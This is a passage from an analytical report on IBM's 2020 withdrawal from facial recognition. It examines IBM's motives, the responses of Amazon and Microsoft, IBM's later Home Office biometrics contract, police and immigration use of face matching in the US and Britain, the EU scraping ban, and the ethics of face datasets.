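IBM seems to have removed the face function before the letter. IBM's *public class VisualRecognition*, the reference page for version 8.4.0, lists operations for classifying images and training custom classifiers but none for faces. The release notes for that version show no change to Visual Recognition, so IBM probably removed the function in an earlier one, perhaps in February 2020 or before. This evidence is indirect. A customer with an older kit might have been able to call the function for some time afterwards, and IBM does not appear to have published the date it stopped working.

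The rest of the service, which labelled scenes and objects, ran for almost eighteen months after the letter. An IBM notice shows that it closed on the same day as another Watson service, Personality Insights. In March 2022 IBM removed both from its Java kit along with three other discontinued services, including two that analysed text, Natural Language Classifier and Tone Analyzer. Concern about facial recognition would not explain why IBM dropped text-analysis tools, so the closure looks more like part of a general reduction in Watson services.

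It is hard to identify a product that IBM stopped selling on 8 June 2020, the date of Krishna's letter. The company had reportedly withdrawn a video analytics product in 2019, and the Watson face function had apparently gone by the spring of 2020. Some products must still have been in use, because IBM promised to support existing clients, but it did not say which ones. Krishna's statement that IBM "no longer" offered the software was accurate, and the letter made the withdrawal public.

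### Explanations for the exit

The next day, the press treated the letter as a moral stand. Meyer (2020), in *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*, called it the boldest move yet by a big technology company against discriminatory use of facial recognition. The Washington Times (2020) wrote that the protests had caused IBM to do "an about-face".

The protests can explain the timing of IBM's announcement, but probably not its decision to withdraw. If IBM took months to decide, it must have started before Floyd's death, and perhaps before Krishna became chief executive. IBM did not explain the timing, according to MyJoyOnline's *IBM exits facial recognition business, calls for police reform*.

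An earlier decision could still have been principled. IBM had condemned racial profiling in 2019, and it still supported police reform in March 2021, when Padilla (2021) wrote to Congress in favour of the reintroduced bill, by then named after George Floyd. However, none of the four reasons in that letter concerned facial recognition. The principle IBM stated in June 2020 also does not fully explain its withdrawal, because a company opposed only to mass surveillance and profiling could have turned away certain customers and kept selling software for unlocking phones or boarding aircraft. IBM's best defence, which Krishna did not offer, is that the seller of a ready-made product has little control over what buyers do with it, so the only reliable way to prevent abuse is to stop selling it.

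IBM's general policy hardly changed either. In autumn 2020 it asked the US Department of Commerce to limit exports of facial recognition in specific cases. Ventas de Seguridad's *IBM Calls for Regulation to Control Exports of Facial Recognition Technology* quotes Padilla describing the request as in line with the previous year's call for precision regulation. IBM had left the market but still wanted other companies to be able to sell the technology under rules.

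Legal and reputational risk is another plausible motive. Bernoff admired the letter but thought IBM's position was practical as well as moral, because the company did not want to sell and maintain systems that could lead to lawsuits or boycotts. By June 2020 IBM had faced the New York and Davao City reports, the complaints about Flickr photos and the start of Vance's suit. Ending research would reduce the chance of new claims, which fits what IBM told The Verge, but leaving the market would not remove its liability for measurements it had already made. No public statement by IBM connects the exit with the lawsuit.

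The third possibility is that IBM had little to lose. If the face function had already disappeared from a major cloud service without an announcement, it was probably not earning much. In 2018, a commenter on the security trade site IPVM (in *IBM made cops a tool to search surveillance video by skin color*) wrote of "how badly IBM has floundered with video analytics" and said the company had been largely absent from the field for years. That is one observer's opinion about a related product, and no revenue figure for IBM's face software appears to be public. Bernoff instead assumed that the stand would cost IBM some sales, but expected it to win the company allies in Congress and the next administration.

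These motives are compatible, and the evidence does not show how much each one mattered. The product records best fit the explanation that facial recognition was a small business for IBM, since the company had withdrawn many of the products that can be traced before it wrote to Congress. IBM therefore gave up less than the first headlines suggested. The letter still affected companies with more to lose, such as Amazon, which announced a one-year pause in its own sales two days later.

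## What happened after the withdrawal, 2020 to 2026

Within three days of IBM's letter, Amazon and Microsoft announced limits on police use of their facial recognition software. But police in Britain and immigration agents in the United States use the technology more widely in 2026 than they did in 2020. IBM itself has a contract to build a face-matching system for the British police.

### Amazon and Microsoft

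On 10 June 2020 Amazon barred police for one year from using the facial recognition in Rekognition, its cloud service for analysing images and video. In *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*, the company said it hoped this would give Congress time to regulate the technology. Organisations that search for missing children and trafficking victims could still use it. Courthouse News reported that it was unclear whether the pause covered federal agencies, and Amazon did not answer questions about this.

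Microsoft followed on 11 June, when its president, Brad Smith, said the company would not sell facial recognition to US police departments "until we have a national law in place, grounded in human rights" (Vanian, 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police from using its facial-recognition*). This had little immediate effect on Microsoft's business, because it was not supplying any US police department at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police* (2020). Amazon did have police customers, including a sheriff's office in Oregon that used Rekognition to compare faces from surveillance cameras with old mugshots.

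There is fairly direct evidence that IBM influenced Microsoft. Explaining Microsoft's decision, Smith said, "I think it's important to see what IBM has done," according to City A.M.'s *Microsoft trumps Amazon in refusal to sell facial recognition software to police*. Amazon's statement did not mention IBM, and Pisani (2020) reported in *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology For A Year* that the company gave no reason for acting when it did.

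Amazon had been under pressure for much longer. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, had revealed two years earlier that Amazon was selling its Rekognition software to police, and had led a campaign against the sales ever since (ACLU, 2020). Some of Amazon's own employees objected too. Shareholders voted on proposals about Rekognition on 27 May, twelve days before IBM's letter, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition*. *Gender Shades* had also tested Microsoft's software alongside IBM's.

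The protests and the police reform bill in Congress put pressure on all three companies at once, so they could have acted within days of each other without any imitation. But Amazon had resisted the campaign for two years and gave way two days after IBM withdrew. IBM's withdrawal probably made it easier for the other two companies to respond to that pressure when they did.

Amazon extended its pause indefinitely on 18 May 2021, according to the ACLU of Washington (2021), and confirmed in 2023 that it was still in force. The pause covers only face comparison by police in criminal investigations, an Amazon spokesperson told Computer Weekly after a Justice Department disclosure raised questions about the FBI's use of Rekognition. A former employee, Charles Forrest, has alleged in a lawsuit that Amazon broke the pause by selling Rekognition to British police. Amazon maintains that it has kept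 its word, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*.

In 2022, Microsoft retired or restricted tools that estimated traits such as age, gender and emotion from a face, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026). IBM had dropped its own age and gender estimates at least two years earlier, but the report does not link the two decisions. Microsoft's published policy in 2023 barred use of its face service "by or for state or local police in the US". This did not cover federal agencies or foreign police.

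### IBM's contracts with the British government

In September 2020 IBM asked the US Department of Commerce to limit exports of "1-to-many" matching, which it considered the kind of facial recognition most open to abuses such as mass surveillance and racial profiling, according to CRN's *IBM calls for limiting export of facial recognition software*. It was much less worried about one-to-one matching, such as unlocking a phone. IBM also wanted controls on high-resolution cameras and on the computing equipment that certain unnamed governments would need for such systems, according to Focus Malaysia's *IBM*.

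IBM was already working on police searches in Britain. In August 2020, two months after the letter, news emerged of its £7 million contract with the Home Office, the British interior ministry. IBM was to build a platform that let police search several databases and look for matches using the Police National Database's existing algorithm, according to Biometric Update's *Home Office signs £7M deal with IBM to build controversial biometric database*.

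A larger contract followed on 28 June 2023, for a Biometrics Matcher Platform. The Home Office (2023) first gave its value as £65.7 million, and a week later the Home Office (2023) corrected this to £54.7 million, before tax, for a term of up to eight years. The work has five stages:

1. IBM takes over an existing service that compares fingerprints from crime scenes with those on file.
2. The platform takes on the other police fingerprint searches.
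3. The Home Office moves its immigration fingerprints and faces onto the platform, along with software for matching them.
4. Passport photos and the records of other immigration schemes follow.
5. Police get face matching.

Wilding's *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*, a joint investigation by Liberty Investigates and The Verge, brought the contract to wider attention that August. Kojo Kyerewaa of Black Lives Matter UK accused IBM of stepping over "the body and memory of George Floyd" to win it. Matt Mahmoudi of Amnesty International argued that no one-to-many facial recognition is compatible with human rights law and that IBM should honour its earlier statements. IBM replied that the platform was not for mass surveillance. It would help police and immigration officers identify suspects from stored fingerprints and photos, and it could not take in video, which systems that pick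 faces out of a crowd normally need.

The contract is consistent with the letter's statement about general-purpose software, because a platform built for one ministry is not general-purpose. The face-matching algorithm seems to come from the French company Idemia. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) describes tests of an Idemia algorithm for "strategic facial matching", the same term the contract uses for the police system. IBM therefore appears to supply the computers and the software that passes searches to Idemia's algorithm.

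Krishna's pledge not to condone mass surveillance, even with other companies' software, is harder to apply. IBM is right that searching stored photos for a suspect differs from scanning everyone in a street, but whether such searches amount to mass surveillance depends largely on which photos the police can search. In the fourth stage, passport photos go onto the platform that will handle police searches in the fifth. It is unclear from the contract notices whether police will have access to those photos. If police do have access, a search could cover a large part of the population, most of whom have never been suspected of a crime.

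The contract fits IBM's other statements less well. IBM had told The Verge in 2020 that it would stop developing facial recognition, and integrating another company's face matching into a national system comes close to developing it. The platform also performs one-to-many matching, which IBM had described to the Commerce Department as the most dangerous kind. IBM had asked for limits on exports of such systems, not an end to all sales, so the contract does not contradict its request. But it does weaken the claim that IBM left the market on principle.

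Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics, and ‘general purpose’ fear* points out that if IBM defined "general purpose" now, it would look like changing the terms after the fact. IBM's web post containing the letter also disappeared, apparently in early 2022, according to TechSpot. Bidding for the contract closed that May, but no evidence connects the two events.

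### Police and immigration use in the United States

Smaller companies that specialise in facial recognition kept selling it to police after 2020, unaffected by the promises IBM, Amazon and Microsoft had made. The best known in the United States is Clearview AI, which lets police search a database of faces that it scraped from websites and social media.

Congress did not pass a comprehensive law on facial recognition in the time Amazon had offered it. The United States still has no such federal law, according to IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026). Democratic lawmakers reintroduced the bill in September 2026. It would bar federal agencies from using the technology until Congress passed a law allowing it, and would tie some police grants to similar bans by states and cities.

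Some states have set their own limits. Oregon and New Hampshire forbid facial recognition with police body cameras, and Colorado and Washington require a warrant or court order for some uses, such as continuous surveillance. But 35 states have no clear, binding standards for police, according to the Reason Foundation's *Our privacy laws need upgrades to address the spread of facial recognition*.

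Immigration enforcement has become one of the most disputed uses of facial recognition. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents use a smartphone app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people's faces. The app sends each photo to a Customs and Border Protection matching service, which searches for the person in government records. Bloomberg Law's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* reports that agents have used the app on protesters as well as on suspected undocumented immigrants. According to the Congressional Research Service, ICE does not have to let people refuse a scan, and it keeps each photo for 15 years.

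Federal agents used the app during a large immigration operation in Minnesota in early 2026. The opinion article *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) calls the app's role "integral" and cites the city of Minneapolis's estimate of 4,000 arrests. That figure covers the whole operation and does not show how many arrests depended on a face scan. In a Minnesota lawsuit, a US citizen claims that agents detained him after repeatedly trying to scan his face.

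*ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reports that ICE also plans to offer a face-scanning app for checking immigration status to potentially more than a thousand other agencies. In February 2026, four Democratic lawmakers proposed a bill to ban ICE and Customs and Border Protection from using facial recognition and make them delete the data they had collected (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use*, 2026).

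Agencies have expanded their use of facial recognition without waiting for the national dialogue that Krishna had asked for. IBM's exit did not prevent this and probably could not have, since IBM was a minor supplier by 2020.

### Police use and planned laws in Britain

British police mostly use facial recognition after an incident. They compare a face from a security camera, phone or social media page with photos of people they have previously arrested, and run more than 25,000 such searches a month, according to techUK's *Home Office launches consultation on legal framework for police use*. Live facial recognition scans everyone who passes a camera and compares their faces with a list of wanted people. In January 2026 the Home Office agreed to pay for 40 more vans with live cameras, bringing the total to 50, enough for every force in England and Wales to have one, according to Statewatch's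 *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*.

Fixed live facial recognition cameras in Croydon, south London, led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The police also reported 10.5% less crime in the area than a year earlier, but this before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the cameras from other changes. At the Notting Hill Carnival in 2026, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaking their conditions.

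The bias in facial recognition that Diversity in Faces was supposed to help reduce persists. In December 2025 the ICO, Britain's privacy regulator, issued its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). In it, deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said the ICO had just learned of "historical bias" in the algorithm used with the Police National Database, and that she was disappointed nobody had told it earlier. The Home Office says police can start using a replacement in 2027, and that independent tests found the replacement highly accurate and unbiased.

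The Home Office also plans to use live facial recognition in immigration enforcement. A campaigner from the3million, which represents EU citizens in Britain, warns that errors in immigration records could cause the system to flag the wrong people (The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026)). Better algorithms would not prevent such mistakes, because the software could identify someone correctly and officers would still stop a person who had every right to be in the country.

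In November 2026 the British government announced plans for a specific law on police use of facial recognition. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) promises an independent body to monitor police use and enforce standards. In extreme cases, the body could seek a court order to stop a force using the technology. Police could use live facial recognition cameras only where they believed wanted people might be present, and all facial recognition software would need independent testing for bias. These rules are not yet law. The government plans to include them in a Police Reform Bill, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026).

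Like the rules IBM proposed in 2019, these plans would restrict particular uses instead of imposing a ban. But the government presents them as a response to its own public consultation, and there is no evidence that IBM's proposals or its 2020 letter influenced them. As a contractor, IBM would benefit from a law that gave police a clearer right to use the system it is building.

### The European ban on scraping faces

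The European Union's AI Act has a rule closer to the original dispute over Diversity in Faces. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases through "untargeted scraping" of face images from the internet or security cameras. Clearview AI's database is the obvious example of what the ban is meant to stop.

A dataset made like DiF would meet part of this description. IBM collected the photos automatically and was not looking for particular people, so the collection was untargeted in the ordinary sense. Nobody had chosen the photos for the people in them, although IBM could argue that it worked from a fixed list of links and did not crawl the web. The Creative Commons licences would probably not help IBM, since the ban does not depend on copyright.

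DiF would probably still escape the ban, because it was not a facial recognition database. Software uses such a database to identify a new face by comparing it with stored ones. DiF had no names or identity labels, and its terms forbade recipients from using it to identify anyone. The Act also exempts AI systems developed solely for scientific research, and IBM described DiF as academic work. The identity-labelled training set that IBM planned in 2018 would have been more likely to fall under the ban, though it too was meant for training software, not for looking people up.

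The ban would therefore do little for someone in Greg Peverill-Conti's photos who complained that nobody had asked them. The EU's general data protection law might help more, since it covers photos of identifiable people whatever the purpose. The Illinois law also applies as soon as face measurements are collected.

### Face datasets after Diversity in Faces

Other large face datasets were withdrawn at about the same time as DiF. In 2019 Microsoft took down MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of about 10 million photos of some 100,000 people that it had gathered from the web. The University of Washington retired MegaFace in 2020. Like DiF, MegaFace used Flickr photos from the Yahoo collection, but it grouped them by person so that developers could train and test recognition systems. Neither withdrawal affected copies that people had already downloaded.

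Krishna's letter cannot have caused the removal of MS-Celeb-1M, which happened a year earlier, and it probably did not cause the end of MegaFace, since it did not mention datasets. The complaints about DiF in March 2019 may have mattered more, because they showed that people objected even when a company collected faces to reduce bias. But journalists and researchers were examining several collections at the time, so the DiF dispute was only one source of pressure.

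Datasets are still needed to find and correct bias. The Congressional Research Service describes a 2025 study sponsored by the US Department of Homeland Security. In some of the study's realistic tests, some systems built on older, non-proprietary methods detected the faces of 99.7% of lighter-skinned people but only about 76% of darker-skinned people. This result makes IBM's use of an unchecked face detector to build DiF look like a more serious flaw. A detector with a gap that large would have removed about a quarter of the darker faces before IBM measured any of them.

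Sony took a different approach with FHIBE, using only photos of people who had agreed to take part. Released in 2025, the dataset is for testing whether software that analyses images of people is biased. It contains far fewer faces than DiF, and getting consent limits how large a dataset can be. If finding each person in DiF, explaining the project and recording an answer took only five minutes, 0.97 million faces would take about 80,000 hours, or more than 40 years of full-time work. Five minutes is optimistic, since some of the photos show strangers whom the photographer could not name.

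A smaller set is often enough for testing. With 300 faces in a group, a developer can measure an error rate of 10% to within about 3.4 percentage points. *Gender Shades* exposed the gap in IBM's software with only 1,270 portraits. Consent is a much greater obstacle for training, where developers want as many varied faces as they can get, and for measuring rare errors. A police search may compare one face with millions of others, so even a very low rate of false matches can lead officers to the wrong person. A few thousand volunteers are too few to measure such a rate reliably.
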